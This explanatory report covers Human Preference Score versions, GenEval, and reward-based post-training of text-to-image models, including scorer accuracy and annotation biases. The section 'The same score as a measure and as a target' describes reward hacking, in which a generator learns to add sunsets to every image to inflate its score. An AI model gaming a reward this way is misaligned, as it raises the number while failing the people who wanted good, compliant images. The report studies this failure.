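# The Human Preference Score and GenEval as measures of text-to-image models, and how to compare post-training methods at an equal number of reward queries

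## Text-to-image models, what aligning them means, and what a reward is

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or FLUX, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Asking people to compare thousands of pictures for each new model is expensive, so researchers also rank models with automatic scores. This report covers two of these scores, the Human Preference Score (HPS) and GenEval. HPS is a family of trained models (v1, v2, v2.1 and v3) that predict which of two images people would prefer. GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt published in *GENEVAL* (2023), is a set of 553 templated prompts with an automatic check of whether an image shows the right objects, counts, colours and positions.

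Both scores began as ways to measure finished models. Many researchers now also use them as rewards, training a model further to raise its score. A score that works well as a measure can still be a bad training target, and this causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

### From noise to an image

Most models in this literature are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. A diffusion model is trained on captioned pictures. The training program mixes random noise into each picture, in amounts ranging from a little to enough to hide the picture almost completely. The network estimates the noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise.

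Once the network can do this at every noise level, it can generate a picture by reversing the corruption, starting from pure noise. In each denoising step, the network estimates the noise and a solver removes some of it. This repeats until the picture is clean. Early steps settle the layout, such as where the bench and the dog go, and later steps fill in texture and detail. Many systems run these steps on a compressed version of the picture and decode the result into pixels at the end.

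Flow matching describes the same journey as motion. The network learns a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which a half-noisy picture should move at a given moment. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used a simple version for Stable Diffusion 3, in which a straight line joins each training picture to a sample of noise:

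x(t) = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The mixture is the picture at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1, and the velocity along the line between them is always the noise minus the picture. Generation goes from t = 1 back to t = 0. The trained network's paths curve because many different pictures could lie behind the same noisy mixture, and the network learns an average of their velocities. If the paths were straight, one step would be enough, but models often take tens of steps, each of which requires a run of the network.

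*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats both diffusion and flow models as ways of transforming a simple noise distribution into the distribution of real pictures. *Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a deterministic flow that has the same distribution of noisy pictures as the random diffusion process at every noise level. The samplers differ in a way that matters for training. A diffusion sampler can add fresh randomness at every step, whereas a standard flow sampler is random only in its initial noise, so the same prompt and noise sample always give the same image.

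Users can strengthen the pull of the prompt at generation time by raising the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the technique behind it. During training, the program blanks out the caption for a random share of the pictures, typically a tenth, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without one. At each generation step the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates:

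guided prediction = prediction without prompt + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number ω is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 the sampler overshoots that prediction in the direction of the prompt. According to Lai and colleagues, this usually makes the images match the prompt more closely but vary less. Ho and Salimans define their scale w as ω − 1, so a 3 in their notation is a 4 in the formula above, and comparing settings across papers requires checking which convention each one uses. Guidance changes the images without any training, so a comparison of two models at different guidance scales partly measures the effect of the scales.

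### What "alignment" covers

Suppose a model receives the prompt "a red bench to the left of a blue dog" and produces two images. The first is beautiful, with low evening sun and wet leaves, but the dog is brown and sits to the left of the red bench, so both its colour and its position are wrong. The second looks like a phone snapshot from an overcast day, flat and a bit cluttered, but it correctly shows a red bench to the left of a blue dog.

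*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as changing a model so that its outputs fit specified human preferences or values. This includes matching the user's intent, producing images that people find attractive or realistic, and avoiding harmful content. Even without harmful content, which is a separate topic, the definition combines several things that the example of the bench and the dog shows to be distinct.

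Prompt compliance is whether the image shows what the prompt asks for, apart from how good it looks, and only the snapshot complies. Visual quality is how good the image looks, apart from the prompt, and the evening photograph looks much better. Human preference is which image a person picks when asked to choose, and it mixes compliance with quality in no fixed proportion. Someone illustrating a children's book about a blue dog needs something like the snapshot, but someone idly comparing the two pictures may well pick the evening photograph.

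People can judge these things separately. Esser and colleagues showed raters pairs of images and asked which one "faithfully follows" the text and, in a separate question, which was of higher quality and more pleasing. Models trained on general preference data instead combine aesthetics, realism and the match with the text into one number, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. That number can rise because images match the text better or because they look better, and it can rise even when the match gets worse if the images look good enough. Lamba and colleagues also note that two users can reasonably want different colour palettes or styles for the same prompt, so a single preference score is at best a summary of a particular group of raters.

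### FID, CLIP and CLIPScore

Earlier automatic measures avoided preference data altogether. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A researcher runs both sets through an image-recognition network called Inception, summarises each set of outputs by its mean μ and its covariance Σ (how the outputs vary together), and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

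where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. Ghosh and colleagues describe FID as a heuristic for how realistic the images are, and the formula makes its main weakness easy to see, since the prompt appears nowhere in it. Shuffle the generated images so that every prompt gets somebody else's picture, and the FID stays exactly the same. It is also a property of a whole set, so it has no verdict to give on one picture of a bench.

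CLIP made it possible to take the text into account. It is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions, and the vectors of mismatched pairs point in different directions. Cosine similarity measures how well an image and a text match. It is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

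Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity of text and image, 0)

The factor of 2.5 is only for convenience. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over the range from 0 to 1. They designed the metric to judge captions for a given photograph, but people who evaluate image generators use it to judge images generated from a given text.

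CLIPScore improves on FID by taking the prompt into account, but Ghosh and colleagues found it weak on prompts that combine several requirements. A plausible reason is how CLIP is trained. Recognizing "bench" and "dog" is usually enough to match a photograph of the two with its caption in a batch of unrelated captions about football and soup. The match rarely depends on which object is blue or which is on the left. The evening photograph, which contains a bench and a dog, could therefore score about as high as the snapshot. When two images do get different scores, the cosine doesn't show why.

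HPS and GenEval address these faults differently. HPS is trained on people's choices between images, while GenEval breaks the prompt into parts and checks each one. The earlier versions of HPS are still CLIP models, trained further on these choices, and GenEval still uses a CLIP model to identify the colour of each object it detects.

### Rewards and post-training

A reward is a score, computed from a finished image and its prompt, that a training or selection method tries to raise. Some rewards come from trained models, such as HPS v2.1, and others from rule-based checks, such as GenEval's. Post-training is the further training of a finished generator to raise its reward. The case for post-training is that ordinary training only teaches the network to reproduce the kind of pictures it has seen. The noise-estimation error used in ordinary training doesn't specifically penalise a brown dog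 when the prompt specifies a blue one.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, start from the obvious goal, which is to make the average reward as high as possible. They then observe that a model trained this way may drift too far from the original. The common remedy is a KL penalty, which changes the goal to

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

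KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the same objective for both diffusion and flow-matching models. The objective has an exact solution, which is to multiply the original model's probability of each image for a given prompt by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

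The size of β strongly affects how much tuning favors higher-reward images. Suppose the original model produces two images equally often, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model produces the higher-reward image about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.01, it does so about 22,000 times as often, so the other image almost never appears. Lai and colleagues say that, in general, a small β gives high rewards but less diversity and a greater risk of instability, while a large β keeps the model near its starting point and limits what it can gain.

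There are four main families of method for raising a reward.

- Policy-gradient reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a decision and the reward of the finished image as the pay-off for the whole sequence. It generates images, scores them, and adjusts the network so that the steps behind high-scoring images become more likely.
- Backpropagation through the reward traces derivatives back from the score, through the image and the denoising steps, to the generator's weights. It then moves the weights in the direction that raises the score.
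- Preference optimisation from ranked pairs takes two images for the same prompt, one ranked above the other, and trains the generator to favour the winner more strongly than the original model did. Diffusion-DPO is the best-known example, and it needs no separate reward model during training.
- Best-of-N leaves the weights alone. It generates N images for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward.

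The families differ in what they require of the reward. Backpropagation needs a differentiable reward, such as a neural network, so it cannot directly use GenEval's correct-or-incorrect result. Policy gradients and best-of-N need only the reward's value. Policy gradients also need some randomness to learn from, and recent versions learn by comparing the scores of a group of images generated for the same prompt. The deterministic flow sampler has no randomness in its steps. Lamba and colleagues describe how Flow-GRPO, a group-based method for flow-matching models, adds it back while preserving the distribution of images at each noise level. For methods that use ranked pairs, the ranking may come from people or from an automatic scorer. With an automatic scorer, the method still uses a reward, but at an earlier stage.

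Best-of-N is simple, but it is a serious competitor when the original model already succeeds sometimes. If one image in twenty has the bench and the dog right, and the reward reliably identifies it, then N = 20 gives a 64% chance of at least one correct image. If only one in a thousand is right, the same N gives about 2%. Uehara and colleagues make the same point about the closely related rejection sampling, and they see it as a main reason to train the weights instead. Best-of-N also has to generate N images for every new request.

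### The same score as a measure and as a target

A scorer might have one small fault, such as a bonus for evening light that has nothing to do with what people want. This does limited harm when researchers only use the scorer to compare models, because every model produces some evening scenes and the ranking may come out much the same. But if they train a model on the scorer, evening light is an easy way to raise the score, so the model soon learns to add a sunset to every image, whatever the prompt. The score goes up while the images get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

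The scorer is the same in both uses, but training searches for high scores, and an image can score highly because it is good or because the scorer is wrong about it. Lai and colleagues list this among the standard drawbacks of training on a learned reward, which is only a proxy for what people prefer. Training can also move the generator away from the kind of images the scorer was trained on. They suggest collecting the human comparisons from models close to the one being trained, which can make the reward more reliable on the kind of images it will score during training.

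This worry predates the current reward models. An earlier form of guidance steered each denoising step with the derivatives of an image classifier. Ho and Salimans asked whether it did well on classifier-based metrics such as FID simply because it was, in effect, attacking classifiers. They designed guidance without a classifier partly to avoid that suspicion.

The usual precaution is a held-out evaluator, a score not used to train the model or to choose which saved version of it to report. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) follows this practice in part. Its methods train on HPS v2.1, which it labels an "in-domain" metric, and it adds other scorers, including PickScore and ImageReward, as "out-of-domain" evaluators. It is easy to optimise for a score without noticing, for example by picking the best of sixteen images by HPS v2.1 and then reporting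 their HPS v2.1, or by choosing a guidance scale because it gave the highest score.

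## How the Human Preference Score is built and what its number means

Each new version of the Human Preference Score changed the people who made the choices, the pictures or the network, and usually more than one of these.

### Version 1: choices from a chat channel

*Human Preference Score* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built the first version from data in a Discord channel where people used Stable Diffusion through a bot. A user typed a prompt, the bot usually returned four images, and the user sent back the one they wanted it to refine. The channel's history yielded 25,205 of these choices, made by 2,659 users over 98,807 images. Wu and colleagues used about 20,000 of them to fine-tune CLIP, moving each prompt's vector towards the vector of the chosen image and away from the others. On the remaining 5,000, the tuned model picked the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with 26.1%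 for random guessing, about 33% for the original CLIP and 42.0% for human participants. The model did as well as people on this task, but people are rather bad at guessing which of four images a stranger will like.

The data had limits, and Wu and colleagues named several of them. The choices came from one online community, and experienced users wrote many of the prompts in a style far from ordinary language. Every picture came from Stable Diffusion. The score still carried over to another generator in a small test of 398 pairs, each with one picture from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion. The score matched people's choices 61.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other 63.5% of the time.

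### Version 2: 798,000 comparisons

For *HPS v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues had 57 annotators rank images directly instead of relying on chat logs. Their Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2) contains about 798,000 choices between two images, covering about 434,000 images and 107,000 prompts. The images come from nine generators and from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

Of the nine generators, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 supplied 101,869 images each, CogView2 supplied 73,697, and the other five supplied 400 each. As a result, v2 learned human preferences mostly from images by four generators from 2022.

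The prompts come from COCO captions and from DiffusionDB, a log of user prompts. Users often add stock phrases such as "trending on artstation", which relate more to style than to the picture's subject. Wu, Hao and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove such phrases from the DiffusionDB prompts.

Annotators ranked all the images they saw for a prompt, and each ranking gives a choice between every pair of images in it. A ranking of four images gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. This is how 57 people could produce 798,000 choices, about 14,000 each. The dataset therefore contains far fewer than 798,000 independent judgements, since one careless ranking of nine images can spoil many pairs.

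### From a cosine to a predicted preference

Version 2 is still a fine-tuned CLIP model, so its score is a rescaled cosine, like CLIPScore:

HPS = 100 × cosine similarity of text and image

The factor of 100 only makes the number easier to read. To get a prediction about people, take two images made for the same prompt, with cosines c₁ and c₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers image 1 is

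P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(c₁/τ) / [exp(c₁/τ) + exp(c₂/τ)]

Here τ, the temperature, is a small positive number that sets how strongly a difference in cosine counts. If τ is 0.01, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by 100, so the reported scores can go straight into the formula:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(HPS₁ − HPS₂))]

Wu and colleagues used the version 1 score, multiplied by 100, in this way to select images for a training set. Multiplying by 100 is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.01. The example below assumes the same temperature for version 2.

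Suppose two images for the same prompt score 28.24 and 27.26. The difference is 0.98, and exp(0.98) is about 2.66, so the predicted preference for the first image is 2.66/3.66, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%. The two cosines, 0.2824 and 0.2726, differ by less than 0.01, so a small difference in cosine can change the prediction considerably. The second decimal place of a reported score therefore matters less than the first, but it isn't necessarily noise.

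Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities match the annotators' choices. Write the label as y = (1, 0) if the annotator preferred image 1, and (0, 1) otherwise, and write ŷ for the two predicted probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

loss = y₁(log y₁ − log ŷ₁) + y₂(log y₂ − log ŷ₂)

The term for the losing image is zero, so the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the winner. In the example, the loss is 0.32 if the annotator preferred the first image and 1.30 if the annotator preferred the second. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the paper on version 3, uses a closely related loss. Its supplement proves that the loss above is the same as the one from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Different names in this literature therefore often refer to the same calculation.

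The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to both would change neither the prediction nor the loss. Training therefore doesn't push the model to give a good picture of a dog and a good picture of a castle the same score, and a score of 28 has no fixed meaning. According to the *HPS v2* documentation, scores should only be compared between images for the same prompt.

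### Why a gap between two averages is not a win rate

Wu, Hao and colleagues rank generators with a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, 800 in each of four styles: animation, concept art, painting and photo. A generator makes an image for every prompt. Within each style, the prompts are split into ten groups of 80, and the benchmark reports the mean of the ten group averages and how much those averages vary. Some prompts tend to produce higher scores than others, so the benchmark gives every generator the same prompts to make their averages comparable.

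The numbers 28.24 and 27.26 in the example are the average animation scores on this benchmark of Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a model derived from Stable Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The formula converts the gap for one pair of pictures, and very different sets of pairs can have the same average gap, so these averages don't imply that people would prefer Dreamlike's picture 73% of the time.

If Dreamlike scores exactly 0.98 higher on every prompt, its predicted preference is 73% on each one. The average gap is also 0.98 if Dreamlike scores 5 points higher on a quarter of the prompts, perhaps because the older model garbles a certain kind of scene, and 0.36 points lower on the other three quarters. In that case, its average predicted preference is about 56%.

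To calculate a win rate, a researcher has to keep the scores for each prompt and either count how often one model outscores the other, or convert each gap between their scores to a probability and average the probabilities. Both methods rely on the scorer's predictions, so how well the win rate matches people's preferences depends on the scorer's accuracy.

### How accurate version 2 is

Accuracy here means the share of test pairs in which the image people preferred also has the higher score. On the HPD v2 test set, HPS v2 reaches 83.3%. For comparison, a single annotator predicts another's choice in 78.1% of pairs and matches the averaged ranking of the whole group in 85.0%.

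The averaged ranking is easier to match because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks. A scorer trained on many people's choices also resembles an average more than any single annotator, so the 85.0% seems the fairer comparison. By that standard, v2 is a little worse than a person at predicting the group's ranking, and comparing it only with the 78.1% makes it look better than it is.

The test set is also fairly easy. It includes pictures from generators such as GLIDE and LAFITE, which are so far behind DALL·E 2 that many of the pairs are easy to judge. *HPS v2* reports results on a second test set, with similar annotation but with images from ten better generators. There the accuracy of v2 falls to 73.2%, and that of a single person to 65.4%. Much of the drop must come from people disagreeing more when the pictures are closer in quality, since no scorer can predict all the choices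 of people who disagree with each other.

### Version 2.1

Wu, Hao and colleagues released v2.1 in 2024, explaining in one line that they had trained it on "higher quality datasets". It is only slightly more accurate than v2, at 84.1% on the HPD v2 test set and 74.8% on the newer one, but its average scores for the same generators cover a range almost four times as wide. The v2 averages run from 23.55 for GLIDE to 27.86 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a range of 4.3 points, while the v2.1 averages run from 14.51 to 31.34.

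The order of the models also changed. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 ranks first with v2 but fifth with v2.1, where the refiner version of Stable Diffusion XL ranks first. Dreamlike still has the highest v2.1 score for photos, so its drop comes from the three illustrated styles. The two versions apparently give high scores to somewhat different looks in paintings and animation, so a ranking near the top of the table can depend on which version a researcher uses.

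The score gap between Dreamlike and Stable Diffusion 1.4 on animation prompts is 0.98 with v2 and 4.84 with v2.1. At a temperature of 0.01, the predicted preference for the higher-scoring image in a single pair is about 73% with the smaller gap and 99% with the larger one. People's tastes did not change between the two releases, so a one-point gain represents a different amount of improvement in each version. *HPS v2* advises against comparing scores between the two versions.

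Versions v2 and v2.1 are easy to mix up. The software package contains both under the name "hpsv2". Its benchmark function uses v2 by default, but its introductory example for scoring images asks for v2.1. A paper that reports "HPSv2" without specifying the version could mean either. Some papers also leave out the factor of 100 and report 0.28 where others report 28.

### PickScore and ImageReward

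Two other preference scorers from 2023 are often reported alongside HPS. One, PickScore, is also a fine-tuned CLIP model. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes the web app that collected its data. A user writes a prompt and picks one of two images, and the app then replaces the rejected image with a new one. As in version 1 of HPS, users judged images they had requested themselves. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), PickScore learned from about 500,000 such choices.

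ImageReward uses BLIP, a different image-text network, and about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, who rated each picture on prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. *Arena-T2I Hard* concludes that ImageReward's score gives more weight to prompt match than PickScore does.

*ImageReward* (2023) also tests the early scorers in best-of-64 selection on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Human judges compared each selected image with an unselected one from the same model. On prompts from real users, they preferred the selected image 67.2% of the time with HPS v1, 72.2% with PickScore and 73.3% with ImageReward. All three clearly help with selection. ImageReward's one-point lead over PickScore is small, and the team that built ImageReward ran the test.

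### Version 3

By 2025, image generators had improved well beyond those in HPD v2, so Ma and colleagues built a new dataset, HPDv3, with 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. It adds images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3. It also adds 57,759 high-quality photographs from the internet, as examples of the top of the quality range, and 331,955 images from Midjourney, whose users had already recorded their choices on Discord.

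The annotation was stricter as well. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, and candidate annotators had to agree with them on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence of at least 95% went into training. Average agreement, by Ma and colleagues' measure, rose from 59.9% in HPD v2 to 76.5%. Annotators were instructed not to judge images only by how well they matched the text, so the labels again reflect both prompt match and appearance.

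The network is new too. Where versions 1 and 2 encode the image and the text separately and compare two vectors at the end, version 3 uses Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model that processes both together. (Some later papers, *Arena-T2I Hard* among them, name the newer Qwen2.5-VL, but the released configuration of *HPSv3* points to Qwen2-VL.) A small network on top then produces two numbers for each image, a mean μ and a spread σ. Together these describe the score as a Gaussian, or bell curve, instead of a single value. The predicted preference averages over both curves:

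P(1 preferred to 2) = ∬ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁ | μ₁, σ₁) N(r₂ | μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same function as in version 2. If two images have means 2 points apart and no spread, the formula gives 88%. If each has a standard deviation of 2, it gives about 73%. The wider curves overlap more, which pulls the prediction towards 50%. During training, this lets the network express doubt about a hard pair, so a mistaken label does less damage.

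People report only the mean, μ, so two images with the same μ get the same score even if the network's predicted uncertainty is much higher for one of them. Unlike a cosine, the mean has no upper limit. It can also be negative. On the HPDv3 benchmark of 12,000 prompts, average scores range from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Ma and colleagues report on four test sets. Each row gives the source of the human choices, and chance accuracy is 50%.

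| Test set | CLIP (no preference training) | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v1 | HPS v2 | HPS v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 48.6 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 76.9 |
| HPD v2 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| ImageReward | 57.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 66.8 |

On HPDv3, version 3 is 11.6 points ahead of version 2. *HPSv3* gives the gain as 19.3% in its text, but the figures in its table give a relative increase of 17.8%. The lead is smaller on the other test sets. On ImageReward it is only 1.1 points, and v3 and v2.1 both score 66.8%. Version 3 was also trained on data from the same sources as those test sets. The *HPSv3* supplement lists 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward and 250,000 from HPD v2 among its 1.52 million training pairs.

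Surprisingly, version 2 does 2.9 points worse than version 1 in the Pick-a-Pic row. This may be because version 1 learned from people choosing among pictures they had requested, as Pick-a-Pic users do, while version 2 learned from annotators ranking pictures for other people's prompts. If so, what counts as "human preference" depends quite a lot on who is choosing and what they want the picture for.

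Ma and colleagues also tested which changes produced the gain. A CLIP model trained on the new data reaches only 63.5% on HPDv3, less than version 2. The new, larger network trained on the old HPD v2 data reaches 66.6%. Reaching 76.9% requires both the new network and the new data. The Gaussian score contributes little by comparison, since the same network with an ordinary single score reaches 76.3%.

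Capable vision-language models don't predict preferences well without special training either. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored each picture by the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B would answer "yes" when asked whether it was a good image of the prompt. These scores matched people's choices in 56.6% of the ImageReward pairs, about the same as plain CLIP.

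### Ranking pictures and ranking generators

Many users of HPS care less about single pictures than about which generator is better. Ma and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's positions in the two rankings. The rank correlation with the human ranking is 0.94 for version 3, 0.87 for version 2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP.

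With only eleven generators in the benchmark, these values are easier to interpret as ranking errors. If one generator is ranked three places off and the three it passed each move by one, ρ is about 0.95. If it is five places off and the five it passed each move by one, ρ is about 0.86. Version 3's advantage over version 2 is roughly the difference between these two errors. The improvement is real, but a different set of eleven generators could easily change the second decimal place of ρ.

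The score can have a correlation of 0.94 and an accuracy of 77% on single pairs because averaging over thousands of prompts reduces the effect of individual errors. Some generators are also so far apart that even a simple scorer would rank them correctly, such as Kolors and Stable Diffusion 2.0. The leading generators are harder to rank. Kolors leads FLUX.1-dev by 10.55 to 10.43, and for a single pair with that gap, the predicted preference for the higher-scoring image is at most 53%. Version 2 gave three of the leading generators identical scores.

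### HPSv3++ and the problem of comparing versions

*HPSv3++* (June 2026) extends version 3 to images from stronger generators and from generators partway through post-training. Its new dataset has about 212,000 pairs, all from Qwen-Image, a recent generator that HPDv3 does not include. For each prompt, annotators chose the best and worst of six images, once for how well they followed the text and once for how good they looked. This gave about 95,000 text-following pairs and 117,000 aesthetic pairs. These labels are the first in the HPS family to separate the two criteria, though the scorer still outputs a single number.

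Its accuracy on HPDv3 is 86.7%, almost ten points above version 3. Accuracy is only 76.5% after the first stage of training, which uses the new human labels. The gain comes in the second stage, which adds unlabelled images from weaker and stronger generators and a loss term that ranks images from different generators against each other. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognising which generator made an image, which helps when a test pair compares two generators.

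That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rises in the second stage on pairs where Qwen-Image made both pictures, from 74.7% to 79.1% for aesthetics and from 79.8% to 88.1% for text-following. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the team removed pairs from the dataset when version 3 and another automatic judge both disagreed with the human label. That removed some of the cases that a scorer descended from version 3 would get wrong.

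An HPSv3++ score depends on two inputs besides the image and the prompt. The first is an estimate of how capable the generator is, which the network infers from the images. The second is a number t between 0 and 1, supplied by the user, for how far post-training has progressed. The same picture can therefore receive different scores. On a fixed set of Qwen-Image pictures, raising t from 0 to 1 increased the average standard deviation of the scores within a group from 0.99 to 1.21. A result from HPSv3++ is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports t.

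Scores from different versions of the Human Preference Score aren't comparable. Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages 27.17 with v2, 26.38 with v2.1 and −0.24 with v3, the last on a different set of prompts. No fixed formula can convert one version's scores into another's, because the versions also rank the same images differently. A comparison between two generators therefore needs the same version and the same prompts for both. If an older paper used a different version, the only safe option is to score its images again.

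## Where the Human Preference Score departs from prompt compliance and from human judgement

Suppose a researcher scores two models with the same version of HPS on the same prompts, and one comes out clearly higher. It is tempting to conclude that this model is better aligned. *Cosmos 3* (2026), for instance, presents HPS v3 as a score that reflects people's judgements of "semantic alignment, realism, and aesthetic quality". Getting from the higher score to the better-aligned model takes three premises:

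1. People prefer images that comply with the prompt.
2. The score can tell apart models of similar quality.
3. Only real improvements raise the score.

All three are partly true.

### When looks and the prompt conflict

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) includes the guide given to its annotators, which has two criteria, image quality first and the match with the text second. If one picture is more attractive and better made, or the other is badly distorted or blurred, annotators are told to rank the better-looking picture first even when the other fits the prompt better. They are told to rank by fit with the prompt only when the two look about equally good.

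The guide illustrates the rule with two prompts. For a pair of skis standing up against a gate, it ranks the sharper picture first because the other is blurred and gives the skis no clear outline. For a cat with two horns on its head, it ranks a well-drawn cat with elf ears in place of horns above a blurred picture with repeated parts and severe structural faults.

By the same rule, the evening photograph of the brown dog ranks above the plain snapshot of the blue one. A scorer that learned these labels perfectly would rank that pair wrongly for prompt compliance. Its accuracy on the HPD v2 test set would not reveal the error, because the test labels follow the same guide. The guide also warns that machine translation can garble names in the prompts, so at least some annotators were checking pictures against a translation.

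The labels are consistent with the rule. The Aesthetic Score Predictor, a small model that never receives the prompt, picks the preferred image in 76.8% of the HPD v2 test pairs. Plain CLIP, which measures how well the image matches the text, is right on 65.1%, and v2 on 83.3%. A scorer can therefore reach most of v2's accuracy from the image alone. Some of this is probably correlation, since generators that made better-looking images also tended to follow prompts better. On ImageReward's test set, whose annotators had different instructions, the same predictor is right on only 57.4%.

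The rule has a reasonable defence. In 2022 a picture could match its prompt and still be so smeared that few people would want it. Wu and colleagues also encouraged annotators to use their own taste, so the guide was not a mechanical procedure. The resulting score still depends partly on the prompt. Wu and colleagues single out CogView2 as a generator whose pictures look good but follow instructions less well, and its v2 score is below that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in all four styles.

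Version 3 does not rank its criteria in this way. Its annotators considered prompt match, aesthetic quality and overall coherence, and *Arena-T2I Hard* counts this broader set of criteria among its strengths. However, the annotators may not have checked the prompt carefully. Ma and colleagues print the response records for two pairs, with average times of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds and one answer in under a second. Two pairs are a tiny sample, but some HPDv3 prompts are captions a paragraph long, and six seconds is too short to check a caption of that length against two images.

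The test results for v3 are mixed. On pairs of Qwen-Image pictures, *HPSv3++* reports that v3 agrees with people just under 75% of the time about looks and 73.3% of the time about text-following. Those rates are close, although the team had removed some pairs that v3 got wrong. On MJ-Bench, a public test set for image scorers, v3 is right on 97.6% of the pairs that test quality and 69.0% of those that test alignment. The quality pairs may be easier, but a scorer that gets almost a third of the alignment pairs wrong measures compliance poorly. HPSv3++ was trained on separate text-following labels and does hardly better, at 69.8%.

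*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a failure in which the prompt asks for a black-and-white image, but v3 gives 10.95 to a colour picture and 9.28 to a black-and-white one. Ignoring the spread, that gap corresponds to an 84% predicted preference for the colour picture. The paper suggests using a vision-language model to check compliance first, then using v3 to compare only appearance. This would reverse the order in the v2 guide.

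Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked for such conflicts. They had a language model rewrite 300 COCO captions to ask for qualities that people usually count as faults, such as poor lighting, smudged outlines or an oppressive mood. They then used v3 to score two pictures against the rewritten prompt, one that followed it and one made from the original caption. In their three printed examples, the one made from the original caption scored higher, by 14.56 to 11.89, 10.43 to 6.50 and, for a prompt that asked for a noisy, low-quality image, 11.56 to 0.17. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score 10 to 15.

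Few users ask for ugly pictures, so these examples don't show how often the conflict arises in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues think the score is working as intended, because its builders trained it to reward what most people find attractive.

### Models of similar quality

Wu and colleagues report the accuracy of v2 for each pair of generators that made the pictures. The table shows some of these accuracies alongside how often annotators agreed with each other on the same pairs, both in percent.

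| Generators compared | HPS v2 accuracy | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 98.8 | 93.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DALL·E 2 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 72.0 | 65.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQGAN+CLIP | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| VQ-Diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 51.5 | 61.6 |

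HPS v2 is almost never wrong when it compares a model with a generator as weak as GLIDE. It is wrong more than a quarter of the time when it compares two neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, which is closer to the comparison a researcher usually wants to make. The test set has 400 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly four or five points, and 51.5% is indistinguishable from chance.

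In the first four rows, HPS v2 stays above the rate at which people agree with each other, so the low figures are mostly due to the task. A researcher can compensate by using more prompts.

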